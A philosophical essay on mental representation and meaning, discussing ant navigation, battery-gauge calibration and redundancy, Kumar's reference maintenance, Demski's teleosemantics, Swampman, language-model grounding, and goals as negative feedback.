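A system that keeps track of something out of contact needs some internal state, but a critic can deny that the state has to be a representation. An egg timer keeps running while the egg is out of sight in the pan, and we can explain everything it does by describing its spring. The super-sunflower may be just a motor that turns at a constant speed. One could also describe the home vector as just a quantity in the ant's brain that rises and falls as the ant walks and eventually makes it stop.

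But the home vector does more than an egg timer. It changes with the ant's route, so it can lead the ant home from places where it has never been before. It also affects several kinds of behaviour, including which way the ant walks, when it starts to search and whether it follows a smell. So it would probably pass Ward's test for directive representations, which a thermostat's dial would presumably fail.

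Shea, like Papineau in his lobster trap example, thinks that purely neural explanations of behaviour leave something out. A neural description of the ants on stilts could explain why they stopped at 15 metres. It would not explain why the same mechanism stops an unaltered ant at its nest after almost any journey, because that explanation has to mention the nest. Ants presumably have the mechanism because it does this.

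The vector's content is still quite limited. Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) discusses an example from Smith's later work, in which someone tells a computer to copy a file to a USB stick, but a trickster swaps the stick for another just before the computer does so. The computer copies the file anyway, because it cannot distinguish the original stick from whatever stick is in the drive. The home vector has the same limitation. It helps an ant reach its own nest rather than a similar one nearby, but only because the two are in different places. If someone replaced the nest with another colony's, the vector would lead the ant there just as well. The experiments therefore support the claim that an ant represents where its nest is, but they give no reason to think that the vector represents which nest it is.

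## Reference maintenance

An ant's home vector becomes less accurate as the ant walks, so the ant has to correct the error or cope with it. Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, thinks this kind of work is central to meaning. He calls it reference maintenance, the compensating work that keeps a local state tied to the same distant thing while conditions change. Smith was mainly interested in what happens when contact breaks, but Kumar's idea also applies when signals keep arriving and can't be fully trusted. Kumar calls his essay on the subject a draft and says he has not made the ideas particularly clear, so parts of the argument below are a reconstruction.

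### A battery reading of 84%

Kumar's main example is the battery indicator on his laptop, which reads 84%. He thinks the reading means several things at once. From nearest to furthest, these include:

1. The pixels on the screen form the shape "84%".
2. The software that displays the text received the number 84.
3. The battery's controller calculated 84% as its estimate of the charge.
4. The battery really is about 84% charged.

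"Means" here is close to what Dretske called indication, since we can learn each of these things from the reading if the equipment is working normally, so the list raises the distality problem again.

Kumar observes that nearer meanings are usually harder to disrupt, because fewer things can come between them and the reading. If a bug passes on the wrong number, the software still received 84, but the controller may have calculated 60. If the controller itself is wrong, only the fourth item is false. Another of his examples is orange leaves, which mean that the leaves contain less chlorophyll, the weather has been cooler and autumn has begun. A drought could turn the leaves early, in which case they would still contain less chlorophyll, but autumn would not have begun.

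This ordering holds only by default. The thermostat with three sensors matched the room's temperature more often than it matched any one sensor's reading, because the other two sensors could override a faulty one. Kumar argues that correcting errors in this way can make a distant meaning robust.

Reference maintenance includes preventing disturbances, for example by shielding a wire from electrical interference, and detecting errors. The *Smart Battery Data Specification* (SBS Implementers Forum, 1998), an industry standard for batteries that report their own condition, allows the battery to send an extra byte with a message so that the laptop can check whether the message arrived intact. Maintenance also includes calibration, which corrects errors that build up slowly.

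Suppose a laptop battery held 5,000 milliamp-hours (mAh) when new, but wear has reduced this to 4,000. The gauge still starts from 5,000 and subtracts whatever the laptop uses. After the laptop has used 640 mAh, the battery is 84% full (3,360 out of 4,000), but the gauge reads 87% (4,360 out of 5,000). When the battery runs out, the gauge still reads 20%. A full charge from empty can let the gauge measure the new capacity.

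The standard also requires the battery to report the margin of error in its charge percentage. This margin is expected to grow until something makes the estimate more certain, such as a full charge from empty. Like the variance in a Kalman filter, the margin shows how much to trust the estimate.

### Three copies and a vote

Another way to protect a distant meaning is to use several copies of each part and let them vote. von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied how to build reliable machines this way, and he treated error as "an essential part of the process" rather than an accident. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, give the formula for three copies. If each copy works with probability *r*, independently of the others, then at least two of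 them work with probability

*r*³ + 3*r*²(1 − *r*) = 3*r*² − 2*r*³

Suppose ten links connect the charge to the screen, and each holds 99% of the time. All ten hold with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If we triple each link and take a majority vote, each link holds with probability 3 × 0.99² − 2 × 0.99³ = 0.9997, and the chance that any of the ten fails falls from nearly 10% to about 0.3%.

It matters where the votes take place. If we tripled the whole chain and voted only at the end, the result would be 97.4%, because the vote could go wrong when two copies failed, even at different links. Lyons and Vanderkulk consider a computer with a 37% chance of completing its task without a failure. By their formula, tripling the whole machine would reduce this to about 31%, because voting lowers the chance of success when each copy is more likely to fail than to work. But they calculate that dividing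 the machine into 60 equally reliable parts and tripling each would raise the chance to 95%.

These figures hold only if the voting circuits never fail. Lyons and Vanderkulk show that if the voters are imperfect, dividing a machine too finely makes it less reliable. A laptop also has to show the result on a single screen, which no other screen can outvote if it fails.

The assumption that copies fail independently is more important. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that all copies of one link fail together, perhaps because they all use the same wrong figure for the battery's capacity. The chance that the whole chain holds is then:

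| Copies of each link | Independent failures only | With the shared failure as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.4% | 85.9% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 94.99% |

Adding copies cannot raise the last column above 95%, because the copies all agree when the shared failure occurs. *The Stability of Biological Systems* reports that von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds at which his neurons fire, and still think, speak and walk. If the whiskey affects all the neurons in the same way, a vote among them gives no protection. Checks that fail for different reasons help more, such as comparing the charge used with the battery's voltage.

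### From maintenance to autonomy

Kumar connects this work with autonomy, by which he means a system's ability to function on its own in the world. One can set out his argument as follows:

1. The best way to understand a system's compensating mechanisms is as working to keep one referent stable.
2. That referent sets the standard of correctness, so the system is broken, or someone has deceived it, when its state no longer matches the referent.
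3. An autonomous system must act appropriately in its wider circumstances, but it can act only through local mechanisms.
4. Local actions add up to something coherent on a larger scale only if the system's local states stay tied to the distant things they are about.
5. So autonomy requires reference maintenance.

The third premise is hard to deny, since it follows from the fact that nothing acts across a gap. The others need more defence.

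### Whether the machinery stabilises something nearer

The first premise has some force because a correction is evidence of what a state is for. Recalibration changes the controller's estimate. If the reading were about that estimate, 87% would already have been correct, and there would have been nothing to fix. Similarly, if the controller corrects for a faulty current sensor, the reading is not about what that sensor registers.

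Corrections can also distinguish between quantities that people might loosely call "the charge". The SBS standard defines two percentages. The first compares the remaining charge with what the battery can hold now, and the second with what it was designed to hold when new. With 3,360 mAh left, the worn battery is at 84% by the first definition and 67% by the second. Texas Instruments (2023) still uses the first definition in a manual for its battery gauges. A gauge that returns to 100% at every full charge, however worn the battery, is working correctly only if it reports the first percentage.

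The percentage isn't about the time left either, although that is what Kumar says he cares about. Playing a game drains a laptop faster than reading does, but the gauge doesn't lower the percentage in advance to allow for this. The standard has a separate figure for the minutes remaining.

However, the controller can respond only to the signals that reach it, such as voltage and current, and has to detect a full battery from them. We could therefore describe all its corrections as keeping the reading matched to a complicated pattern of signals, without mentioning the charge. The same difficulty arose with perceptual constancy. The charge better explains why people find the reading useful, since a laptop runs on charge and not on signals about it. But that explanation depends on how people use the reading, not just on how the controller maintains it.

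How a reading is used also affects the second premise, about correctness. Under the standard, a reading of 50% with a margin of 10% means the true figure is between 50% and 60%. A true figure of 58% is acceptable, but 48% is not, although it is much closer to the reading. This makes sense if the designers thought an unexpected shutdown was worse than some unexpected extra time. To tell when a reading counts as correct, we therefore need to know how much errors in each direction matter, as well as what the referent is.

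### Whether maintenance presupposes reference

Suppose a mechanism changes a battery reading from 87% to 84%. The change corrects an error if the battery is 84% full, but introduces one if it is 87% full. We seem to need to know what the reading is about before we can call the change a correction. If so, maintenance cannot give the reading its referent.

High mutual information is too weak a test of whether a mechanism maintains a link, though it lets us describe maintenance without mentioning reference. A mechanism would pass if it kept the mutual information between a state and a distant condition high despite various disturbances. Floating would pass, because it keeps the height of a boat's deck in step with the tide through changes in wind and current. But when the boat runs aground and the tide keeps falling, the deck no longer matches the sea, and nobody would say that the deck is wrong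 about the tide.

A selected function would explain the difference between the boat and the battery gauge. The gauge's corrections exist because they keep the reading matched to the charge, whereas the boat doesn't float in order to match the tide. Kumar allows that mechanisms can maintain reference without anyone intending them to, as evolved ones do, but he doesn't want the explanation to depend on history. In *Dialogue on What It Means For something to Have A Function/Purpose* (2024), a conversation with John Wentworth and Steve Petersen, he thinks a heart that formed by chance in a swamp would have the function of pumping blood. Evolution explains how hearts came to have this function, but he wants to know what about a heart gives it that function.

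Wentworth suggests that we can model something as optimised for an objective if mentioning the objective makes its description much shorter. Sometimes the shortest way to specify a thing is to say that it is whatever does best at some objective, within certain constraints. For example, describing how someone trained a neural network to play the board game Go may take far less space than listing all the numbers inside it. The same criterion would apply to a heart from a swamp as well as to an ordinary one.

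Petersen likes the idea but points out that we can also compress the description of a rock by giving the laws of physics and the conditions in which it formed. He also wonders whether the proposal can capture the sense in which a heart is supposed to pump. Kumar thinks it can, if we add that things which work for purposes we care about are supposed to go on working. That addition makes the answer depend partly on somebody's concerns, not just on the heart itself.

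Wentworth's approach might break the circle when applied to the battery. "Whatever keeps this number close to the charge" could be a short description of the gauge's design, without assuming that the number is about anything. But "whatever keeps this number close to what these signals suggest" may be nearly as short. So the approach could show that the gauge is for matching something without showing how distant that thing is.

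### Who does the work

In the same conversation, Kumar asks who or what enforces the standard that a representation has to meet. For the battery, the designers, the controller and the user all help enforce it. The designers anticipated many sources of error and built in protection against them. The controller makes corrections while the battery is in use, but the user may need to fully discharge and charge the battery so that the controller can recalibrate. Battery University's *Calibrating SMBus Batteries with Impedance Tracking* says that most users have little patience for this, so the gauge gradually becomes less accurate.

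A battery gauge still represents the battery's charge when its calibration has not been maintained. If it stopped representing the charge whenever maintenance lapsed, its reading could not be wrong at the very time we would expect errors. The SBS standard reflects this by providing a signal for lost calibration, after which the laptop should warn the user to be sceptical of the battery's data. Petersen makes a related point with an example he half remembers from a lecture by the philosopher Peter Railton, in which an old solitaire program snaps a card back if the player tries an illegal move. Since the player cannot break the rule, it is doubtful whether the rule is a norm, and a standard of correctness likewise has to be something a system can fail to meet.

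Who maintains the reference matters more for autonomy. If work done in advance didn't count, most animals would count as having little autonomy, because evolution did much of that work for them. If it counted fully, a well-shielded gauge that never corrected itself could be as autonomous as an animal that constantly adjusts to its surroundings. Kumar treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which suggests a compromise. A system is more autonomous if it can handle more disturbances without outside help, whoever built the mechanisms it uses. A gauge that recalibrates during ordinary use is then slightly more autonomous than one that can recalibrate only after its owner drains the battery.

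This still doesn't make the battery an autonomous system in any ordinary sense. Petersen distinguishes functions that serve someone else, like a hammer's, from functions that benefit the system they belong to. The battery's estimate mainly serves the laptop's owner. It may also protect the battery, since the electronics can signal the charger to stop before overcharging damages it, but making the battery last longer seems to benefit us rather than the battery. Maintaining reference therefore isn't enough for autonomy, and Kumar claims only that autonomy requires it.

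Even this weaker claim depends on the fourth premise, which has two possible counterexamples: the catcher who reaches a ball without working out where it will land, and the magnetic bacterium, which functions on its own but can't correct for a misleading field. Kumar could reply that the catcher must keep watching the ball and that the bacterium is autonomous only in a narrow range of conditions. This seems reasonable, but it makes the claim more modest. Autonomy clearly requires that a system's actions stay suited to distant conditions. Maintaining an internal state that refers to those conditions is one way to achieve this, probably most useful when surroundings change in ways that a simple response can't handle.

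### Referents that maintenance helps to create

Kumar also claims that maintenance can partly bring its own referents into being. He writes in one heading that referents can be "entirely subjective", but in the text beneath it he claims only that maintenance partly determines a thing's boundaries and what makes it the same thing over time.

The battery supports only a mild version of this. Its chemicals exist whatever the gauge does, but "84% charged" depends on what counts as full and empty. Even the amount of charge remaining depends on how quickly one draws it out, so the standard specifies a rate. But the battery could already deliver a certain amount at each rate before anyone chose one, so the choice picks out a referent and doesn't create it.

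A bank balance is a better example. The number on a customer's phone refers to the balance in the account, but no pile of coins in a vault makes that number correct. The balance exists because banks keep records, compare them and correct discrepancies. Their procedures also help determine what the balance is, for instance by settling when a payment counts as having left the account. But the balance is not simply whatever those procedures produce. If a bank loses track of a deposit, its records are wrong even if they all agree, and the customer has grounds to complain.

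## Meaning as optimisation for accuracy

A bank's records refer to a customer's balance partly because people and software keep checking and correcting them. In *Meaning & Agency* (2023), Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, proposes more generally that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. That process may be natural selection, a person drawing a map or a brain revising a belief. Demski calls this theory teleosemantics, though he is less interested in biology than most philosophers who use that name. He takes it to be the same idea as Kumar's reference maintenance.

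### Maps and map-readers

People often compare a belief to a map and the world to the territory it shows. Demski finds the comparison useful, but he thinks it leaves out what gives a map its meaning. A street map means something to people who can read it, and they can read it because they already have beliefs about streets and symbols. If those beliefs are maps too, they seem to need a reader inside the head, whose own beliefs need another reader, and so on without end.

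Demski avoids the problem by imagining a map that draws itself. It is a map of the town because the process that draws it keeps adjusting the lines to match the streets, whether or not anyone reads it. Such a process need not have beliefs. Natural selection, for example, has none, but it fitted the honey bee's dance to the location of nectar.

One objection is that the regress comes back in another form. To work out what the word "thermodynamics" refers to, we may have to look at the physicists who shaped its use, and then explain what their thoughts refer to. The obvious answer is that something shaped their thoughts too, and if we go back far enough we reach processes without minds. This ends the regress, but it means that what a single word refers to may depend on a very long history.

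The theory also explains why a map is about a town but the town is not about the map. Mutual information could not explain this because it is the same in both directions. If a map shows two streets meeting when they don't, either redrawing the map or extending a street would make the map match the town, but a mapmaker redraws the map. Similarly, someone who wants to say truthfully whether a window is open chooses words to fit the window, rather than opening the window to make the words true.

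This is the distinction between directions of fit again, and Demski accepts that his account mainly covers states that should match the world, leaving out goals. But goals create a difficulty for it. Builders who follow a planner's drawing put the streets where it shows them, so they optimise the town to match the drawing. Taken literally, Demski's formula implies that the finished town means the drawing. The same problem arises with a chameleon that changes its skin to match a branch, since few people would say that the skin is about the branch.

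Demski can exclude these cases through his definition of fit. A map fits a territory if it carries a lot of information about the territory that we can decode through a specific intended correspondence, such as a language. The town doesn't fit the planner's drawing in this sense, because nobody intends us to use the town to find out what is in the drawing. But the theory then depends on the intended correspondence as much as on the optimisation, and that correspondence also needs an explanation.

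A rival theory would determine meaning by overall fit instead of optimisation. This is like laying a semi-transparent map over the territory, sliding it around until it matches as well as possible, and counting whatever still doesn't match as false. Demski objects that a blindfolded man in Paris who thinks he is in London might have a detailed picture of his surroundings that is wrong throughout. A defender could say that the man's many earlier, true beliefs fix what this picture is about, but Demski doubts that they would always do so. The fit theory also makes the meaning of each part depend on all the others. If someone writes a love letter on a map, the letter shouldn't affect what the map's symbols mean. On Demski's theory it doesn't, because each symbol's meaning depends on what someone optimised that symbol to reflect.

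### Endorsement

The theory relies on optimisation, which *Meaning & Agency* tries to explain through the way one agent regards another. Demski starts with an example from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will reach the airport, but not which turns your friend will take. Demski calls this kind of agency "Vingean agency", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. We recognise it when something is better than we are at choosing the steps towards a goal.

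His formal version uses the idea of endorsement. To endorse a process is to be willing to adopt its conclusions if you knew them. In the case of beliefs, one probability distribution P₁ endorses another, P₂, about a claim X if

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p

In other words, if Alice learned that Bob gives X a probability of *p*, she would give it the same probability. Suppose Alice and Bob both think a tossed coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails. Bob then looks at it and becomes nearly certain. Alice would now adopt Bob's belief about the coin, but Bob wouldn't adopt hers. Demski thinks this asymmetry matters, because if we could endorse only opinions identical to our own, we could never learn from anyone.

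Endorsement also applies to choices. Alice endorses Bob as pursuing some goal if she would copy whatever he chose if she had that goal herself. For example, a passenger endorses a driver as trying to reach the airport if she would take whatever turns the driver takes if she wanted to get there. Demski calls this control endorsement when the goal concerns the wider world, and he says that seeing something this way means seeing it as an agent.

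Belief is the special case in which the goal is accuracy. Suppose Alice has to report a probability *q* for X, and loses (1 − *q*)² points if X is true and *q*² points if it is false. If she thinks the probability is *p*, her expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If she would copy Bob's report to lose as few points as possible, she must also be willing to adopt his probability. On Demski's account, we see meaning in something when we would adopt its answer to be more accurate.

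This definition doesn't solve the distality problem, as the thermostat with a single strip shows. On the earlier figures, someone who can see only that the strip is bent should think it 86% likely that the room is warm. That person would therefore endorse the bend if we read it as a belief, held with probability 0.86, that the room is warm. But the bend also makes it 95% likely that the strip is warm, so we could equally well read it as a belief, held with probability 0.95, that the strip is warm.

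If we can choose any reading we like, everything passes the test. We can take any event, work out what probability Alice would give to X after learning of it, and call that number the event's "belief" about X. Alice then endorses it automatically. Tree rings would have beliefs about the age of the tree, and a coin toss in Lima would have a belief about rain in Oslo, equal to the probability Alice gave rain before she learned of the toss.

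Demski knows that his definition needs a suitable interpretation of Bob's state. The quotation marks in the formula stand for a translation of that state into Alice's terms, and he says that interpreting it as a probability is an extra step. He also borrows the notion of belief from other theories for now, and presents the account as a sketch. Something has to determine the right interpretation before endorsement can apply, so endorsement can't replace the appeal to what a state was optimised for.

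This gives some support to the common complaint that the word "reflect" in Demski's theory assumes what the theory should explain. If reflecting something means carrying information about it, too many things reflect it, and if it means representing it, the definition is circular. Demski's intended correspondence falls between the two, but "intended" seems to describe somebody's mind. The best reply is probably that selection can establish a correspondence without intending anything, as it did with the bees' dances, though this relies on Millikan's account of how consumers use a signal.

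Another difficulty is that we endorse only those who know at least as much as we do. A reader of the essay pointed out that Alice won't endorse Bob's chess moves if she is the better player, even if Carol would. Similarly, someone who knows that the room is cold won't adopt the thermostat's "belief" that it is warm, but this is when we want to say that the thermostat is wrong. Demski suggests judging from the standpoint of an interpreter with less information or less time to think, such as Alice before she looked at the room. The thermostat's answer is worth adopting from that standpoint, so it can count as a false belief. This seems a good way to allow for error, but there are many less informed standpoints, and Demski has yet to say which matters.

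### Lies and the linguistic community

Some models of signalling define meaning as what a hearer infers, so they treat a lie that the hearer has seen through like an honest confession. Demski avoids this by separating what an utterance makes probable from what someone optimised it to correspond to. If you tell a colleague that her hair is a mess, simply because you noticed it, your words mean that her hair is a mess. She might correctly infer that you dislike her, or that you think of her as a close friend who can take a joke, but neither inference is the literal meaning. The distinction is harder to draw when a socially skilled speaker also chooses words for their implications.

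Lies are harder for the theory to explain, because a liar isn't trying to be accurate. Someone who falsely says "I am very wealthy" chooses those words for their effect on the listener. Demski accepts that on his theory the liar's choice gives the words no meaning, although in the everyday sense the liar certainly means that they are very wealthy. The words get their meaning from the community of English speakers, who correct mistakes, write dictionaries and discourage lying. These practices keep the word "wealthy" matched to people with a lot of money, and the liar takes advantage of that.

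Demski also considers defining an utterance's meaning as the belief the speaker is trying to produce. This would handle the lie directly, but we would then need to say what the listener's belief means. By the same rule, its meaning would depend on what the listener is trying to communicate with it to someone else, or to their future self, and so on indefinitely. Demski doesn't rule out circular definitions in general, but he suspects this one wouldn't restrict meanings very much.

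His own answer raises the question of which practices matter. In card games based on bluffing, players often make false claims about their hands without the words losing their meaning. If someone called a queen a king by mistake, the others would correct the word, but they would accept a deliberate bluff. So rules about how to use words seem more important here than rules against lying. Still, the players learned the words from people who mostly used them truthfully. If nobody had ever used "king" to say something true, it is hard to see what would make one use of the word a mistake and another a bluff.

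A speaker and a community can also optimise the same word for different things. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski imagines saying "wire" when he means a hose. He says a listener could correctly report that he means a hose, and also correctly insist that "wire" does not mean hose. He is trying to match the word to hoses, but the rest of the community is a much more powerful process working against him. Meaning is therefore always relative to some person or group. For example, scientists and the general public use "theory" differently, and neither use is the real meaning of the word.

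This explains why pedantry is sometimes useful. People confuse "imply" with "infer" so often that when we hear one, the speaker may have meant the other. In terms of information, each word therefore carries some of the other's meaning. But correcting the mistake helps keep the two words distinct, even when everyone understood the speaker.

### Statements chosen for their effects

Some agents may choose everything they say for its consequences. If such an agent never aims at accuracy, its choices give its statements no meaning, whether they are true or false. This would be a serious problem if everyone were such an agent, as in simple models of rational choice.

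Demski replies that agents can aim at accuracy as a means to something else. If I want a friend to catch her train, I tell her it leaves at 9:15. I choose the statement for its effect, but it will have that effect only if it is true, so I also choose it for its accuracy. Agents who care only about consequences can also cooperate to maintain a language they can all rely on. Demski admits he would like a more detailed account of how this works.

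He also points out that accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal. A con artist needs to know a good deal about the victim, so the con artist's thoughts can have content of their own even if the lies depend on the community for their content.

But useful signals aren't always accurate. Papineau's vervet monkeys usually give their eagle alarm when there is no eagle, because missing one is so dangerous. If missing an eagle is 100 times as harmful as looking up for nothing, monkeys do better to give the alarm whenever the chance of an eagle is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. If the alarm means that there is an eagle, selection has not made it very accurate, since a monkey that waited for stronger evidence would be right more often. If it means that there is at least a 1% chance of an eagle, it is accurate nearly every time.

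The second reading fits Demski's definition better, but it makes most of the alarms true. On Papineau's theory they are false, because looking up is useful only if there is an eagle. The two theories, both called teleosemantics, disagree about what counts as an error. Demski might say that the alarm isn't a belief, since he counts a state as a belief only if it aims at accuracy. That would be consistent, but it would exclude many simple signals that philosophers in this field want to explain.

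### Swampman and the message in the gas

Demski's phrase "has been optimised" suggests that the optimisation took place in the past. Philosophers test this idea with Swampman, Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, matter there forms an exact physical duplicate of a living person. Swampman walks and talks just as that person would, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content depends on history, his thoughts are not about anything.

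Many people find this hard to accept. In the 2024 conversation with Kumar and Wentworth, Petersen imagines a duplicate of Kumar standing in a swamp and asking for the nearest coffee shop. One might doubt that the duplicate is thinking about coffee, which it has never come across. But if it says the swamp smells terrible, it seems to be thinking about the swamp.

Demski at first said that his theory could allow this. He argued that we can explain Swampman's thoughts very well as optimised to match the world, much as we explain a chess grandmaster's moves by the desire to win. James Diacoumis, commenting on Demski's work, objected that nothing had actually optimised Swampman's thoughts, so Demski had abandoned teleosemantics.

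Demski's reply, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, distinguishes two senses in which something may be optimised. It is historically optimised if some process did optimise it. It is structurally optimised if it looks as though it had been optimised, so that we can predict many of its features by supposing that it was. Swampman is structurally optimised but not, at first, historically optimised.

Structural optimisation has the awkward consequence that symbols formed by chance seem to have meaning. The universe contains so much gas, constantly moving into new arrangements, that somewhere its atoms will probably spell out "1+1=2" briefly. Nobody wrote this, but it matches the truth as well as anything in a textbook, so if structure is all that matters, it seems to mean that one plus one is two. Historical optimisation lets us say that it means nothing. Demski concludes that we can choose either sense,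 depending on what we want to say about such cases.

### Keeping the history

Papineau defends the historical view by comparing it, as Millikan does, with the claim that water is H₂O. We can imagine a different chemical that behaves just like water, but that doesn't refute the claim, which is about what water actually is. Similarly, a theory of content has to account for the thoughts that actually occur. Demski mostly accepts this reply, since Swampman depends on a miracle that will never matter in practice. The reply is a good answer to the charge that Swampman is a counterexample, but it doesn't satisfy Kumar, who wants an explanation of functions that doesn't depend on history.

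Demski also suggests, half seriously, that Swampman does have an optimiser, namely the philosopher who invented him. A reader of his post added that most of the English-speaking human bodies that could form by chance would report memories and thoughts that made no sense. Swampman's make sense only because the philosopher chose him for that reason.

A better suggestion is that Swampman's thoughts begin without content but soon acquire it. As he looks around, his brain starts revising his thoughts to match what he sees, so the brain itself is the optimiser. The message in the gas falls apart before anything like this can happen. This explanation requires a theory that traces content to learning as well as evolution. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly presents Shea's theory as a response to Swampman because it relaxes many of the evolutionary requirements of earlier theories.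 *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) goes further, arguing that teleosemantics needs a scientific account of purpose, but not necessarily one based on natural selection. It proposes starting from the adaptive activity of individual organisms.

If purposes always come from an earlier optimiser, one may ask where the first purpose came from. Philosophers often distinguish the derived purpose of a hammer, which it owes to people, from the original purposes of people. Demski thinks this is the wrong way to distinguish hammers from people. A commenter on his post separates two ideas that philosophers often confuse. Intentionality is original if no other intentionality brought it about, and intrinsic if it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A state could then be intrinsically about something even if someone else made it that way.

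Language models are a practical case of this. Demski mentions that a training algorithm optimised them, people optimised the algorithm, and evolution optimised the people. Developers train a model to predict the next word, then usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this process can make a model's internal states refer to things outside language, such as dogs or elections. A state must carry information about the thing, which it can do through human writing, and training must have selected the state because it carried that information. Their clearest case is further training for factual accuracy, since success then depends on how the world is. They argue more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains, citing models that learned to predict moves in a board game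 and developed internal states that track the board. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026), Cojocariu objects that training selects for adequate language, and that the language's connection with the world really belongs to the human raters. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly argues that further training directs a model's states towards human beliefs. This objection is strongest when raters can't check the facts, because they will then reward a falsehood they believe as readily as a truth. Because people supplied the connection, the model's reference isn't original, but it could still be intrinsic. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes ignoring training history and basing a state's content on how it contributes to the job that designers and users now give the system.

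### Doing without the history

The structural view needs a way to tell that something looks optimised without knowing where it came from. One candidate is Wentworth's test, which came up with the battery gauge, of whether mentioning an objective shortens a thing's description. More exactly, a thing passes if the shortest program that generates it has the form

argmax over *x* of objective(*x*), subject to constraints(*x*)

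and is much shorter than any program of another form. Here "argmax" picks out the *x* that scores highest.

Petersen tests this by imagining that he spends decades collecting pieces of driftwood from around the world that happen to fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. He doubts that the pieces are supposed to fit together, except in the sense that he wanted them to. Wentworth replies that the purpose belongs to the pile, not to the separate pieces. The pieces were not special while they were scattered among all the other driftwood in the world. Once they are together, it is far more likely that someone chose them to fit than that they fit by chance. As the pieces are gradually spread out again, this difference in likelihood shrinks to nothing. An identical pile that formed by chance in a swamp would have the same purpose, since its description would be just as short.

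The same idea applies to the gas. Suppose "1+1=2" takes 40 bits to write, at eight bits per character. A random patch of gas then has a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance (about one in a trillion) of spelling it. For the message to be likely to occur, there must be around 2⁴⁰ patches, and specifying which one contains it takes about 40 bits. In a description of the whole gas, pointing out the message therefore takes about as many bits as it saves. It saves bits overall only if we look at that one patch and ignore how we found it. Demski thinks a theory of meaning has to let us consider things individually like this, so he doesn't expect structural optimisation to exclude the message. But he isn't sure, and says we may need to take an object's context into account.

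The same calculation applies to Swampman at the moment he forms. But we only have to pick him out once, and after that, assuming he has beliefs and desires keeps helping us predict what he does, such as asking for coffee and later complaining about the smell. The message in the gas doesn't help us predict anything the gas does next. A structural theory that considers systems over a period of time could therefore count Swampman's thoughts as meaningful without counting the gas's message as meaningful.

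How much a description saves also depends on what the describer already knows. Wentworth accepts this, so on his view people with different background knowledge may see different things as optimised. Kumar welcomes this dependence, and thinks there could be an objective answer about which patterns are real once we fix a starting point, such as a particular mind, culture or evolutionary history.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further. In what he calls the intentional stance, we predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. As Petersen explains his view, there are no deep facts about what anything is for, and so none about what any mental state is about. If someone starts using a hammer only as a doorstop, most philosophers would agree there is no deep fact about whether its function has changed, but they would say hearts are different. Dennett treats hearts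 and hammers alike. Early wings may have helped animals balance or gather seeds before they helped them glide, and on his view there was no exact moment when gliding became their function. Some descriptions are still better than others, because they let us predict more.

Swampman is an easy case for this view, because we can predict his behaviour as well as anyone else's. The view also doesn't require us to decide whether a frog's signal represents food or something small and dark, since both descriptions may be useful. It may be less satisfying to people who want to know what their own thoughts are about.

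Diacoumis wants to keep real facts about content without making them depend on history. He keeps Millikan's producers and consumers, but proposes that content depends on the causal role these mechanisms play now. Swampman has the same mechanisms as an ordinary person, so his thoughts have content. The gas has no mechanism that produces messages for anything to use, so "1+1=2" means nothing there. If someone read it, the content would belong to the reader's thoughts.

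The views then compare as follows.

| Case | Historical optimisation | Structural optimisation | Diacoumis's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swampman's first thought | No content | Content | Content |
| Swampman's thoughts after he has looked around | Content, if the brain counts as an optimiser | Content | Content |
| "1+1=2" in the gas | No content | Content, if we consider the patch alone | No content |

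Diacoumis's proposal gives the answers that most people probably want, but he recognises two problems with it. First, it may make content depend only on what is inside the system, which many philosophers reject. Second, it may fail to settle which consumer a state is for, since a single state can affect many mechanisms. A selection-based theorist can at least ask which of these effects helped the state to persist. Doing without selection history also makes error harder to explain. If a frog's visual system is damaged so that it responds to the experimenter's hand, its present causal role includes responding to hands. Diacoumis needs some reason to call this a fault, and it is not obvious what that reason would be without the history of frogs.

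## Goals and states that do not yet exist

Demski's theory covers states that some process adjusts to match the world. With a goal, the world should change to match the state. If the boiler is broken, a room may never reach the temperature set on its thermostat.

When someone sets a thermostat's dial, the room is not yet warm, so the setting can't get its content from being caused by the warm room. Past outcomes, however, can cause a present goal. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* points out that when we look for misplaced car keys, we rely on past experience and not on a future event. This explains where many goals come from, but the experience is of earlier searches, and the goal is to find the keys today, which hasn't happened yet.

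Theories of perceptual content therefore don't carry over to goals. On Dretske's definition, a state can indicate only what is already the case. Neander and Schulte determine a state's content by the kind of thing that normally caused it in the past, but the normal cause of a goal is often the lack of what the animal wants. Dehydration causes thirst, so a theory designed for perception would imply that thirst is about lacking water, when it seems to be about drinking it.

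Tugby suggests that being directed at something that may never happen is common in nature, because things have powers they may never use. A lump of salt, for example, is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. This makes goals look less strange, but they can't all be powers, because nothing has the power to do the impossible and people sometimes have impossible goals. For centuries, people tried to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass.

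### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposes a way to study purpose without treating future states as causes. It defines a goal as a final condition in which a thing reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has a goal in this sense, but a clock doesn't, even though people make it for a purpose, because its movement doesn't lead towards any final condition.

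The torpedo works by negative feedback, which means that its distance from the goal controls what it does next. Suppose a machine is steering towards a light and is 8 degrees off course. If each turn corrects a fraction *k* of the error, then

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error

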